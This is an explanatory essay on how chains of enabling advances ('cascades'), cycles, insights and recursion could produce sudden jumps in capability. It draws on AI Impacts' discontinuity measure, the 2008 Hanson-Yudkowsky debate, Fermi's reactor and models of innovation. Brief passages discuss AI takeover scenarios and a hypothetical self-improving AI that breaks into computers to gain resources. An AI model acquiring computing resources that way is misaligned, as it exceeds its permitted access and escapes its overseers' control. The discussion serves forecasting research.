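# Cascades: how one advance enabling the next could produce sudden jumps in capability

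## What counts as a sudden jump in capability

A cascade is a chain of different advances in which each makes the next possible, easier or more worthwhile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence (AI) theorist, used the idea in 2008 in a long-running argument about whether AI will keep improving in modest steps or at some point leap ahead. A cascade could produce what looks like a leap even if the effort behind it never changes.

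The main example is human intelligence. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) dates the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, which is recent given that animals have had brains for about 600 million years. Humans now build cities, and chimpanzees do nothing comparable. This gap opened very late. Farming is about 10,000 years old, so nobody farmed for more than 99% of the time since the split. If steady improvement can open a gap like that, steady work on AI might open one too, perhaps with little warning. Whether it could is hard to discuss without a definition of "sudden" that data could confirm or refute.

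An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a question or a picture, into outputs. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training tunes those numbers, through examples or trial and error, to improve the outputs. Many older AI programs weren't trained, because programmers wrote their rules by hand. Computing power is how much calculation the available chips can do in a given time. AI research and development (R&D) is the work of finding better designs and training methods and turning them into working systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

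### Measuring a jump in years of past progress

A progress metric is a quantity that people track over time to measure capability, such as the rating of the best chess program or the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing. AI Impacts is a research group that has collected cases of abrupt technological change. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a sudden jump, or discontinuity, as an advance that pushes a progress metric well above the level its past trend predicted. The size of the jump is the number of years it would have taken to get as far at the old pace.

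AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* turns this into arithmetic:

size in years = (gain over the last record ÷ past gain per year) − years since the last record

Suppose the longest flight by a model glider rose from 100 metres to 120 metres in ten years, a rate of 2 metres a year. Three years later, a glider with a new wing flies 186 metres. The gain of 66 metres would have taken 33 years at the old rate. Subtracting the 3 years that passed makes the new wing a 30-year discontinuity. The subtraction prevents catching up from being counted as a discontinuity. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes the century's expected progress at once, the formula gives zero.

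AI Impacts calls a jump a moderate discontinuity if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and a large one if it equals at least a hundred. Even moderate discontinuities seem rare in technology.

The formula is less objective than it looks, because somebody has to decide what the past trend was. Estimating a trend takes at least two earlier records, and the result also depends on the shape of the curve. If the glider record had been growing by a constant percentage (about 1.8% a year) rather than a constant number of metres, the same flight would have been about 21 years early instead of 30. The difference can be much larger in real cases. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts the *Great Eastern*, a gigantic Victorian steamship, some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. A hyperbola steepens faster than any exponential, and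 if you fit one to the same data, the ship is 11 or 13 years early. The AI Impacts researchers therefore also judged each case themselves, and reserved "robust" for clear departures from a well-established trend.

Chess has one of the cleaner records. Players and programs receive Elo ratings based on the results of their games, and a higher rating means a player is more likely to win (Our World in Data, *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers*, 2025). The Swedish Chess Computer Association has long run programs against one another and published their ratings. The best program's rating rises in a nearly straight line over the years, with one visible jump. AI Impacts used that jump to illustrate its definition of a discontinuity, dating it to 2007 and equating it to a bit over five years of earlier progress. Its later page, *Historic trends in chess AI*, dates the jump to 2008 and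 equates it to four years of progress, so both estimates fall short of the ten-year mark.

A fair part of the best-known kink in computer chess came from a change in the test equipment. A strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took over the top of the Swedish list just as the association moved some of its programs onto much faster computers. Other rating lists kept their old hardware and also recorded a big jump around then, so the new program was a real advance. But the average program on the Swedish list gained 120 rating points at the changeover, enough to turn an even match into one where the stronger side expects to score about two thirds of the points. The Swedish jump exceeded the jumps on other lists by roughly the same amount.

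AI Impacts deliberately excludes a metric's first rise from zero. When the first Xootr scooter left the factory, for example, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one. The past rate of progress was zero, so the discontinuity is infinite. Every metric that starts at zero has one such jump, so a list of them would mostly record things being made for the first time.

The first AGI would also be a rise from zero, though hardly a trivial one. AI Impacts argues that an invention that matters should also show up on some broader metric with a longer history. The first aeroplane was already about 40 feet wide, a high starting point on a metric that hardly anyone cared about, but it did not go very far, fast or high. If an AI with some new trait transformed the economy, older measures should jump too, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. This seems right for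 most inventions, but it depends on somebody having tracked the right broad metric, and AI Impacts concedes that its own search may have missed jumps in very broad metrics.

### Three meanings of "sudden"

People who say that AI could improve suddenly may mean a step in a metric, which the formula measures. They may also mean two other things, neither of which the formula reliably detects.

Growth can be smooth and still too fast to respond to. A capability that doubled every week would go from a thousandth of some dangerous level to the level itself in ten weeks. There would be no discontinuity, because every value would be on the trend, but a parliament that needs a year to pass a law would experience the growth as a single event. AI Impacts allows for this in the case of a feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI. Each step would be only a little faster than the one before, so there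 would strictly be no jump, but with enough acceleration the result would be "much like a discontinuity from our perspective". In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), Katja Grace of AI Impacts went further and thought that a small group or an AI system could take over the world "without a step change in anything", although Grace considered that less likely than a takeover with one.

A change can also surprise people because nobody measured the earlier stages. For example, cotton gins, which pull the seeds out of cotton, improved in 1747 and again in 1788. Each improvement looks like more than a thousand years of progress in the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. AI Impacts suspects that both figures reflect ignorance about what earlier gins could do, so the jumps might disappear with better records.

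*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though researchers can measure it only vaguely. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal about a better score on some test, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes all of society. Somebody later finds the right metric and sees that the rate of improvement never changed. The numbers are only illustrative, since IQ ranks people against one another and tripling it has no clear meaning. But something like this could plausibly happen with any ability that is useless until it is nearly complete.

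It matters in practice whether the worry is surprise or speed. Good measurement would have removed the surprise from the cotton gins, but it would help much less with a weekly doubling, because even with perfect data everyone would have only ten weeks to respond.

The same advance can be a sudden jump on one metric and smooth progress on another. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, one of the largest discontinuities that AI Impacts found. But AI Impacts found no clear improvement in cost-effectiveness from the first nuclear weapons, though it considered the evidence weak. In 1945 the amount a single aircraft could destroy rose enormously, while the explosive force that a given budget could buy may have changed very little.

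Progress in computer chess looks gradual when measured by ratings, but abrupt when measured by whether the best player is a person or a machine. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* estimates that computers took around 49 years to get from the level of a beginner to the level of the best human. They passed it in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902 and Garry Kasparov, the top human, had 2851. Anyone who followed the ratings could see this coming for decades, but someone who checked only whether the best player was a machine would have seen no change for nearly half a century, and then a single permanent one. The date of the change also depends on the question. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a match in 1997, but one match does not establish that it was the stronger player overall.

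The jump that separates humans from chimpanzees is harder to measure than either of the earlier examples. The number of cities was zero for nearly all of history, and a metric that starts at zero can't give the jump a size, so a broader one is needed, such as population or energy use. Genetic distance is available for the whole period, but it depends on how one counts. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape's genome does not line up one-to-one with another ape's, and that these gaps affect 5 to 15 times as much DNA as single-letter changes. No metric is obviously right for the human case, and anyone who argues from human evolution to AI has to choose one, at least implicitly.

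### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about that choice and much else in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange; "foom" is their word for an AI improving itself extremely fast. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%. Hanson doubted that one machine would pull away from everybody else, but he thought that another transition on the scale of farming or industry might already be overdue, and that after it the economy would double every week to every month, far too fast for most institutions to respond. Later retellings, which tend to cast him as the one who expected gradual change, are therefore only half right. Yudkowsky thought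 one machine might well pull away, since an AI able to redesign itself would be improving its own ability to make improvements. The two also measured progress differently: Hanson looked at population and the use of resources, and Yudkowsky at how unlikely a design a process could find.

Cascades entered the debate as a possible explanation for why humans are so much more capable than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is an imaginary dialogue between two observers who have seen the rest of the universe but never an intelligent species. The sceptic points out that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with early humans, and concludes that they should manage whatever humans manage 95% as well. The believer has half a dozen guesses about why that might be wrong, but no settled reply. The next day, 24 November, Yudkowsky took up one of these guesses in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*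 (2008). On this account, one improvement led to another in the human line, while in the chimpanzee line the chain never started. Natural selection kept the same pace, but each step made the next easier to find, so several million years later the whole series of improvements looks like a single jump. Yudkowsky called this "an unoriginal guess", and added that predicting which things will cascade seems very difficult.

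## Cascades, and how they differ from cycles, insights and recursion

Yudkowsky describes a cascade as "one thing leads to another". Natural selection searches for improvements by making small changes to existing bodies, and engineers mostly make small changes to existing machines. How fast either progresses depends on how much effort goes into the search and how many good changes are within reach. If the effort is constant, as *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* assumes, any change of pace has to come from the supply of good changes. Each improvement alters the design, and the new design may have better options nearby than the old one had. Yudkowsky compares this to falling up the stairs, where tripping up one step makes you more likely to trip up the next.

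Suppose a workshop tests ten new designs a month and one design in 120 works, so its first success takes about a year. That success is a better lathe, which doubles the share of designs that work, and every later success doubles it again. The second success then takes six months, the third three months and the fourth six weeks. The workshop never tested more than ten designs a month, but three of its first four successes came in the second year. Anyone who could date them only to the nearest decade would see a single jump. If the lathe had been useless for making other things, successes would have kept arriving about once a year.

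Under this definition, a cascade can be slow, and it need not put anyone in particular ahead. In *Total Nano Domination*, another post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky granted that computing had seen "cascades and insights aplenty". Programmers use one programming language to build another, and engineers use software to help design chips. Yet no company or country turned an early lead in computing into control of the world.

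### From farming to writing

Yudkowsky's main historical example starts with farming. Farmers stay in one place and do much the same thing every year, so they can trade repeatedly with the same people. This trade led to records of debts, which led to writing. In his account, farming also produced food surpluses and cities, which could support people who spent their whole lives on one craft or subject. Yudkowsky suspected that one such specialist adds more to what people know than a hundred farmers who think about the subject now and then.

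The links in this story work in different ways. Yudkowsky does not separate them, but it helps to do so.

A cascade is a chain of enabling links, in which one advance makes the next possible, easier or more worthwhile. The invention of the transistor made it possible to build an integrated circuit, which is many transistors on one chip. Surplus grain made it easier to specialize in a craft, because a village with grain to spare can easily feed a full-time potter, who would be a serious burden on a band of foragers. Repeated trade made record-keeping more worthwhile, because foragers could already scratch marks on a bone but had few standing debts to keep track of.

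The difference matters when you ask what would have happened otherwise. Integrated circuits could not have existed without transistors. Without a surplus, there would have been fewer potters, and they would have appeared later. Without debts, people would still have had all the skills needed to keep records, but no reason to keep them unless something else, such as a calendar, had provided one. This last kind of link is easy to overlook because there was no technical obstacle beforehand.

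Hanson accepted that farming set off a cascade but disagreed about which part of it mattered. He cared about farming because growth rates rose about a hundredfold. Yudkowsky doubted that a hundred times as many people had produced a hundred times as much useful thought, and credited writing and specialists with the faster pace of history. Hanson replied, in a comment reprinted in the book of the debate, that writing was a historically implausible main cause of the faster growth. He found specialisation more promising, though still hard to see. He is surely right about writing, which is only about half as old as farming and can't explain growth that came before it. But the two were partly arguing about different things, because they measured progress differently and a population can grow a great deal without anyone inventing much.

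Michael Vassar, a commenter on the post, thought the facts fitted neither of them well, since small numbers of unspecialised nomads seem to have contributed ironworking, riding, saddles and stirrups. He also considered Hanson's early population figures basically worthless, because experts couldn't agree even roughly on how many people lived in the Americas in 1491.

### Cycles and Fermi's pile

A cycle is a process whose output feeds the same process again, as when neutrons in a chain reaction release more neutrons. Yudkowsky treated cycles as a special, very regular case of cascades, but it is clearer to distinguish the two, because in a cascade one advance leads to a different one, as farming led to writing.

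His example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of alternating layers of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of them split further atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from each splitting atom that split another atom. If k is below 1, the reaction can't sustain itself. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

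On 2 December, with layer 57 in place, the team began to pull out the last control rod, a strip of wood covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium. At 10:37 they pulled it about halfway out, and the neutron intensity rose, then levelled off where Fermi had predicted. They pulled the rod out a little further several times, with the same result. At 11:30 an emergency rod dropped into the pile and shut it down, still short of the critical point, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. At 3:25 in the afternoon he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the intensity would keep climbing. He let the pile run for 28 minutes, and the intensity doubled every two minutes. After fourteen doublings, it had risen about 16,000 times.

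In that run, k was 1.0006. At 0.9994, about a tenth of a percent lower, the pen would have levelled off again. Yudkowsky argued that one more layer of bricks can completely change how a perfectly regular process behaves, and that someone who expected 57 layers to act much like 56 could have caused a disaster.

Fermi could predict the change because every round of the reaction was like the one before. An economist can likewise measure the return each time somebody turns materials and an hour's work into a product, sells it and starts over. Cascades are harder to predict because discoveries are all different, and there is no obvious unit for counting how many new ones each old one produces. Yudkowsky thought that if improvements set off further improvements regularly enough, one might still look at the overall pattern and estimate an average multiplication factor.

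One reader objected that the story does little to support Yudkowsky's side of the argument. Fermi had a powerful theory and used it to predict the layer at which the pile would go critical. Yudkowsky was warning that theories like Hanson's can miss such a point, but he didn't say where Hanson's went wrong. The objection seems fair, because the pile shows that smooth causes can have abrupt effects but gives no reason to expect one in any particular place.

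### Insights

An insight is one piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Yudkowsky's example is calculus, the mathematics of continuous change, which made many physics problems easier at once. He contrasted it with a parable about creatures that evolve the ability to add five to things, because that solves some problem they have, and later the ability to add six to odd numbers. Eventually the special cases cover almost everything they meet, and general addition would no longer give them any advantage.

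Evolution occasionally produces something like an insight. The ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins from genetic instructions, could make a far wider range of proteins than it was making when it evolved, so every later protein was easier to evolve. A commenter added the example of Hox genes, which help lay out an animal's body. They let evolution change the length of all six of an insect's legs together instead of one at a time.

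The advances that follow an insight don't have to depend on one another. Calculus helps with both the orbits of planets and the flow of heat, and nobody needs to solve the orbits first. In a cascade, the later steps depend on the earlier ones. The two can combine, as when a problem that calculus made easy leads to a new instrument, and the instrument to a new discovery. But an insight can't be run as a cycle because, as Yudkowsky noted, nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful.

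Hanson replied that insights differ enormously in scope, with many small ones and a few large ones. If so, calculus is a poor guide to the typical insight, and anyone who expects insights to cause sudden progress has to explain why a large one should be due.

### Recursion

Recursion means improving the process that produces the improvements. Yudkowsky discussed it the next day in *Recursion, Magic* (Yudkowsky, 2008), and his first two examples are failures.

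A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a computer can run, and an optimising compiler also makes the result faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can process its own code. Normally this speeds it up only once, because the faster version does exactly the same job. Yudkowsky imagined a compiler that usually runs out of time before it has found every possible saving, so that a faster version would find more. If the first round makes it 20% faster and each later round adds a fifth of the previous round's gain, the total rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%.

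EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, worked with rules of thumb such as "investigate extreme cases". It also had rules for changing its rules, which it could apply to themselves. It won a championship in a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. Yudkowsky thought it was in an important sense more recursive than either people or natural selection, but it stopped making progress, even with Lenat helping to weed out bad rules. So recursion doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate or even continue.

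Yudkowsky tried to make the term exact in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Somebody who earns $100,000 a year buys a bond that pays $500 a year and spends the $500. After t years his total earnings are $100,500 × t instead of $100,000 × t, which is still a straight line. Now suppose he holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and puts 80% of the interest into more bonds. His holding grows by 4% a year, to $100,000 × 1.04^t. In general, recursion replaces

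y = F(t)

with

dy/dt = F(y)

In the first equation, the total, y, depends only on how much time has passed. In the second, the growth rate depends on how much has already accumulated.

This doesn't quite fit what he had written ten days earlier, when he used reinvestment as his example of a cycle. Reinvestment seems to fit better as a cycle, because the saver gets richer but the bonds still pay 5%. It would be recursion in the stricter sense if owning more bonds also helped the saver find ones that paid 6%, and then 7%. Fermi's pile is likewise a cycle without recursion, because splitting atoms did not improve the pile.

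Hanson found the term "recursive" ambiguous. He argued that if it means that growth accelerates, nobody knows in advance whether a given process is recursive, and if it means a loop in which each factor helps the next, nobody knows whether the loop will accelerate. He also asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word for changes to the mind's own workings, when so many inventions widen the range of things people can improve. Writing, for instance, must have made people better at inventing. Yudkowsky answered in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that inventing farming or science leaves the brain's circuitry unchanged, while an AI that rewrites its own code changes the thing doing the thinking, and he wanted a separate word for that.

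The philosopher Toby Ord uses the word much more loosely than Yudkowsky. He applies "recursive self-improvement" even to cases where humans still do almost all the work of building the next AI system. By that definition, recursion is already common in AI research.

### Thresholds and stored resources

Some jumps need no chain of advances. A threshold effect is a sharp change in results when a smoothly rising quantity passes some level. For example, a bridge built at a steady pace carries no traffic until it reaches the far bank. Threshold effects can also occur inside a cycle, as in Fermi's pile, which had a threshold at k = 1.

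*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) considers whether human intelligence might have come from one final addition, like the last gear that makes a machine far more powerful. It calls the evidence for this light, because several million years is also long enough for a cascade. It also raises the difficulty that evolution can't leave out a gear and add it at the end, since every ancestor had to be a working animal.

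A jump can also come from resources that already existed but were out of reach, which Yudkowsky called a resource overhang. He described an AI improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. If it then got hold of far more computers, by breaking into them or renting them, it might speed up greatly without first having become any cleverer. One reader thought the nuclear chain reaction was also an example of an overhang, since it resembles a forest fire when the tinder is very dry. That is a reasonable view, because the fire spreads through a cycle, but how much it can burn depends on the dry wood already there.

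The three causes should leave different evidence. A cascade produces a series of intermediate advances, each of some use in its own right. Before a threshold, the results show little progress, however much work has gone in. With an overhang, somebody could have measured the stock of unused resources in advance, and the growth it supports should slow once the stock is used up.

Steady effort can also run into a patch of easy problems by luck. Yudkowsky called this roughness. In the record it would look much like a cascade, with several quick successes in a row, but none of them would have helped produce the next.

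### Two hard cases

*Technological progress and innovation cascades in Watts-Strogatz networks* (Vieira, Gama and Anteneodo, 2026) gives a familiar example of a cascade: the transistor led to integrated circuits, then microprocessors, personal computers and eventually the internet. The early links are solid, because an integrated circuit consists of transistors and a microprocessor is an integrated circuit. The last link is weaker, because the internet's forerunner, the ARPANET, connected its first computers in 1969, before anyone sold personal computers or even microprocessors. Personal computers can't have made computer networks possible, though they did make it more worthwhile to extend a network to people's homes. So this is a cascade, but it branches more than the list suggests. It also contains something close to a cycle, since engineers use each generation of chips to help design the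 next.

Neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, are harder to classify. Vieira and colleagues point out that the early work found wide use only much later, once computing power and large collections of data had become available. The early networks therefore did not set off a cascade when they appeared. Chips later made the necessary calculations practical, and the internet supplied much of the data, so modern neural networks are partly a late branch of the transistor's cascade. Until then computing power and data were bottlenecks, meaning inputs that limit the whole however much the rest improves. The idea came first and the resources later, which is the reverse of an overhang. The change may also have been a threshold effect, but the long delay doesn't settle this, because it is consistent both with results that improved gradually as computing power grew and with results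 that stayed poor up to some level.

Vieira and colleagues go on to build a model, but it can't settle such questions, because a "cascade" in it is one advance spreading among many users, and no advance makes a different one easier. The model has 1,024 agents, such as firms, each with a single number for its level of technology. Now and then one agent improves by a random amount, and its neighbours copy it if the gap is at least as large as the cost of switching. Connections between distant agents raise the peak rate of progress in well-connected networks and lower it in sparse ones.

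### The charge of hindsight

The main objection to explaining history by cascades is that most inventions come after other inventions, so a storyteller can claim that almost any earlier one led to almost any later one. Selection makes the objection stronger, because people tell stories about chains that led somewhere and forget the advances that led nowhere. Yudkowsky largely admitted the problem. He said that cascades are very hard to predict and that even well-recorded ones are difficult to untangle, and he ended his own chain of steps from ape to human with "or something".

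In *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson complained more generally that new theories are far too easy to invent, and said people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas proven before humans existed. Hanson granted that some imaginary observers might not have foreseen it. His concession doesn't help much in choosing a theory, because someone relying on well-tested ideas may miss something new, but so would someone relying on most untested ones.

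Yudkowsky's *Underconstrained Abstractions*, from the following day, makes a sharper version of the objection, aimed at economists. In one theory of growth, people make new ideas by combining old ones. If they combine them three at a time, N ideas allow N!/(3!(N−3)!) combinations, so 100 ideas allow 161,700. But the theory uses only the fact that there are more ideas than people to explore them. Any other theory with that feature would fit the historical data equally well, so the data can't confirm the part about combining. The same objection applies to cascades if they predict only that progress will speed up, because a record of progress speeding up supports a threshold, an overhang or a lucky patch just as much.

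A testable claim about a cascade must list its links in advance and include a prediction of what would happen without each one. Fermi's forecast met that standard. Yudkowsky came close once, when he asked how much faster computers help the engineers who design computers. Computing power was doubling about every 18 months. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the past or future would change that figure by only a month or so either way. A former Intel employee wrote in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion* that this was wrong. Chip designers rely on simulations, and with computers from ten years ahead they might finish a design cycle hundreds of times faster. But better manufacturing processes also depend on physical experiments, many of which would take as long as before. Yudkowsky replied that he had had no idea how much the work depended on simulation.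 Nobody ran the experiment, but his question was specific enough for someone who knew the job to correct him.

The farming story would benefit from the same treatment. The Inca had farms, cities, specialists and careful accounts, but they kept the accounts on knotted cords and never developed writing in the usual sense. So records don't automatically lead to writing, and the claim has to be that they made it more likely. That can still be tested thousands of years later. If records of debts led to writing, the oldest tablets at an unexcavated site should be mostly accounts, with poems and letters in later layers.

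## When a chain of advances dies out and when it runs on

A real cascade can still stop after two or three steps. Most inventions lead to very little, and a chain that reaches from farming to writing is an exception. How far a chain gets depends mainly on its multiplication factor, the average number of further advances that each advance directly sets off. The mathematics for this dates from the Victorian era, when Francis Galton wanted to know why aristocratic surnames died out. A surname passes from a father to his sons in much the way that one advance leads to others.

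### The simplest model

In a branching process, every member of one generation independently produces a random number of members of the next. Here the members are advances. Start with a single advance, and suppose that each one directly sets off m others on average. The next generation then contains m advances on average, the one after that m², and the expected total is

1 + m + m² + m³ + …

Every advance that follows directly from the first starts a chain of its own, with the same expected total, T. So T = 1 + mT, which gives

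T = 1/(1 − m)

as long as m is below 1.

For m = 0.5, the average chain has 2 advances, counting the one that started it. For m = 0.9 it has 10, and raising m by 10%, to 0.99, increases that to 100. At m = 1, the critical point, each generation is on average as large as the one before, so the average chain length has no limit. Above the critical point, the generations grow on average.

Hardly any chain is close to the average length. How much chains vary depends on how the number of follow-ups varies, which is usually modeled with a Poisson distribution. This fits cases where many independent opportunities each have a small chance of success. At m = 0.99, 37% of chains end with the first advance and another 14% with the second, so about half contain at most two advances. The average is still 100 because a few chains are very long, and the standard deviation is nearly 1,000. At m = 0.9, about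 56% of chains contain at most two advances. The typical chain is therefore about the same length in both cases, and someone who had followed a dozen chains might well be unable to tell a field at 0.9 from one at 0.99.

Chains can also die above the critical point, and just above it most of them do. Let Z be the probability that a chain never stops. A chain stops only if every chain that branches off from its first advance stops too. For a Poisson distribution, this gives

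1 − Z = e^(−mZ)

which is the starting point of a model by Sood, Mathieu and colleagues (2010), in *The Interacting Branching Process as a Simple Model of Innovation*. At m = 1.1 the solution is about 18%, so more than four chains in five die out. The survival rate is 58% at m = 1.5 and 80% at m = 2.

Most chains that die out do so early. If ten chains are running at once at m = 1.1, the chance that at least one survives is 86%. The chains that die out at m = 1.1 contain about 11 advances on average, barely more than the 10 at m = 0.9. So a chain of inventions that died out is only weak evidence that conditions were wrong for one that runs on.

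Fermi's pile did not depend on this kind of luck, because it contained many neutrons at once. At its k of 1.0006, a chain started by any one neutron would almost certainly have died out, but the total still grew at a predictable rate. Doubling took ln 2 / ln 1.0006, or about 1,155, generations. Since the intensity doubled every two minutes, a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American report on the bomb project, explains that a small percentage of the neutrons come out late. This delay slowed the doubling and made the pile fairly easy to control.

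The delay between one advance and the next matters just as much for inventions. At m = 1.1, a surviving chain doubles about every seven generations once it is well under way. That takes about 145 years if each advance takes 20 years to lead to the next, but only about seven months if it takes a month.

Smyth also describes how the team predicted the critical point. Neutron activity rose as they added layers and would in theory go to infinity at the critical size, which made it hard to extrapolate. So the physicists divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the activity. This ratio fell in a straight line as the pile grew, which let them predict the layer at which it would reach zero. They needed these measurements because their most cautious earlier estimates had called for a pile about a third taller.

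In principle, one could do something similar for inventions by checking whether the average chain was getting longer. But near the critical point the average depends on a few giant chains, so estimating it would require records of a great many chains. One would also have to decide what counts as one advance.

### Rare leaps and quick follow-ups

A branching process treats all advances alike, but a fishing net opens up more possibilities than a better weight for the net does. *Evolution in leaps* (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, 2015) models early technology in a way that allows for this. People in the model occasionally make a "lucky leap", a groundbreaking invention that does not depend on what they already know. Each leap makes a number of smaller tools worth inventing, called its toolkit. For example, a fishing net creates a use for weights to sink it and may suggest a similar net for catching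 animals on land. People can also combine a leap with existing tools, and some of these combinations are useful. They also forget tools, and if they forget a leap, they lose its toolkit and its combinations too.

The simulation runs in time steps, which could stand for generations or any other period. There are N people, and in each step each of them has a probability P of making a lucky leap. Let L be the average size of a toolkit and u the share of pairs of leaps that make a useful combination. If people try everything at once and forget nothing, the expected number of tools after t steps is

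PNt + LPNt + ½u(PNt)²

according to Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016), in *Game-Changing Innovations*. The terms count leaps, toolkit tools and combinations, in that order. Leaps and toolkits grow in proportion to time, while combinations grow with its square. If people can also combine leaps with earlier combinations, growth becomes exponential.

One of their simulations has 20 people, P set to 0.0008 and no combinations. That makes 0.016 leaps per step, or one every 62.5 steps on average. Toolkits range from 1 to 21 tools, with an average of 11. Each person can invent one toolkit tool per step, so 20 people can fill even the largest toolkit in a couple of steps. No new tools therefore appear for about 60 steps, and then about a dozen appear almost at once. Averaged over a long period, this is only one new tool every five steps. The quiet stretches vary in length by chance, and about one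 in seven lasts more than twice the average.

In this simulation, forgetting limits the number of tools, which climbs at first and then fluctuates around 480, where inventions and losses balance. Most losses involve a single tool, but occasionally a leap disappears along with its whole toolkit, so the total sometimes drops suddenly as well as rising suddenly.

Each of these chains ends after two generations, because a leap sets off 11 tools on average but those tools set off nothing. The record jumps because leaps are rare and the tools that follow them appear quickly. If the tools in a toolkit took hundreds of steps to appear, the toolkits of several leaps would overlap, and tools would accumulate almost smoothly at the same average rate. When Kolodny and colleagues slowed the follow-ups, they got fewer sudden bursts and less stasis in between. They consider fast follow-ups the realistic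 case.

When leaps can be combined, each new leap has more to combine with than the last, so the bursts get larger. If a fifth of all pairs are useful, the 10th leap brings about 2 combinations and the 100th about 20. In one extension of the model, a combination can itself be groundbreaking and open its own toolkit. Under some settings, the number of tools then grows faster than exponentially. In some cases growth also becomes smoother as the number of tools rises and stops looking like a series of jumps, presumably because new leaps come so often that their bursts overlap.

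*Game-Changing Innovations* adds leaps that change the rates of invention and forgetting, which is a mild form of recursion. A better way of getting food can multiply the population by 1.2 to 1.6, and a larger population makes more leaps and forgets less. An invention such as writing can cut the rate of forgetting by 10% to 50%. Either kind of leap raises the level at which inventions and losses balance, so a long plateau gives way to a steep climb and then a higher plateau. These jumps are typically much larger than those caused by toolkits.

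Two simulations with identical settings show how much depends on luck. In one, the inventions that raised the population came far apart, and the number of tools rose in clear steps. In the other, they happened to come so close together that the number of tools had no time to level off between them, and growth looked gradual. An archaeologist with evidence from only one of these histories could easily misjudge the process behind it. Kolodny and colleagues therefore warn against treating a sudden change in ancient tools as evidence that people's brains had changed.

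These large jumps do not come faster as the population grows, but only because the model assumes that each leap is less likely to raise the food supply further when a population is large and already makes good use of its land. This exactly cancels the advantage of having more people who might make a leap. Kolodny and colleagues mention that if larger populations did make such inventions more often, each jump would make the next one come sooner.

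Contact between groups can also cause a burst. Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, simulated several populations and let people move between them, bringing their home group's leaps and toolkits. If two groups each have 40 leaps of their own, a single newcomer makes 1,600 new pairs available at once. The number of tools rises sharply, then falls back as people forget, unless people move often enough to keep it high. A single population of 50 had about 40,000 tools, while the same population split into two isolated halves had about 8,000.

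These simulations probably exaggerate the gap, because they treat every pair of leaps as useful. The burst after contact is also closer to an overhang than to a cascade, since both sets of leaps already existed and people only had to bring them together.

### When every invention can combine with every other

In Sood and colleagues' model, each new invention pairs with every existing one, and each pair produces p further inventions on average. With N existing inventions, the multiplication factor is pN, so it rises as inventions accumulate. If p is 0.01, the factor is 0.2 when there are 20 inventions and 2 when there are 200. People are equally inventive in both cases, but in the second they have more inventions to combine.

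A chain can therefore start below the critical point and grow past it, but it is very unlikely to do so from a single invention. Earlier models had a sharp threshold below which every chain died out. Sood and colleagues showed that the chance of survival is never exactly zero. For small p it is roughly e^(−0.89/p), which for p = 0.01 is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion, so the threshold remains for most practical purposes. A world that starts with many more than 1/p inventions almost certainly takes off.

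The rare chains that survive from a single invention produce about one invention per generation for a long time, barely avoiding extinction. After roughly 0.67/p generations, they start to grow faster than exponentially. Reaching that point takes a long run of good luck, but the explosive growth that follows needs hardly any.

Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, allow combinations of any size, with larger ones less likely to work. In the simplest version, each set of i items produces a new item at a rate of α^i per unit of time. Adding this up over all the sets that one can form from n items gives a total rate of

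(1 + α)^n − 1

They work through an example with α = 0.01 and 10 items at the start. The first new item takes about ten units of time to appear. With 100 items the rate is 1.7 new items per unit of time, and with 1,000 items it is about 21,000. The number of items becomes infinite after 241.7 units on average, with a standard deviation of 12.3. By their formula, it takes about 195 units to reach 100 items, but less than one unit to go from 500 items to infinity. The same rule applies throughout, so no special invention causes the sudden acceleration.

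The outcome is less certain if items can also disappear. When Steel and colleagues gave each item a 1% chance of disappearing per unit of time, seven of their ten simulated runs exploded and three died out. With 10 items, new ones appear at a rate of 0.105 and old ones disappear at a rate of 0.1, so each item leads to about 1.05 others before it disappears, barely above the critical point of 1. With 100 items, that number rises to 1.7, and runs that reached 100 items exploded soon afterwards.

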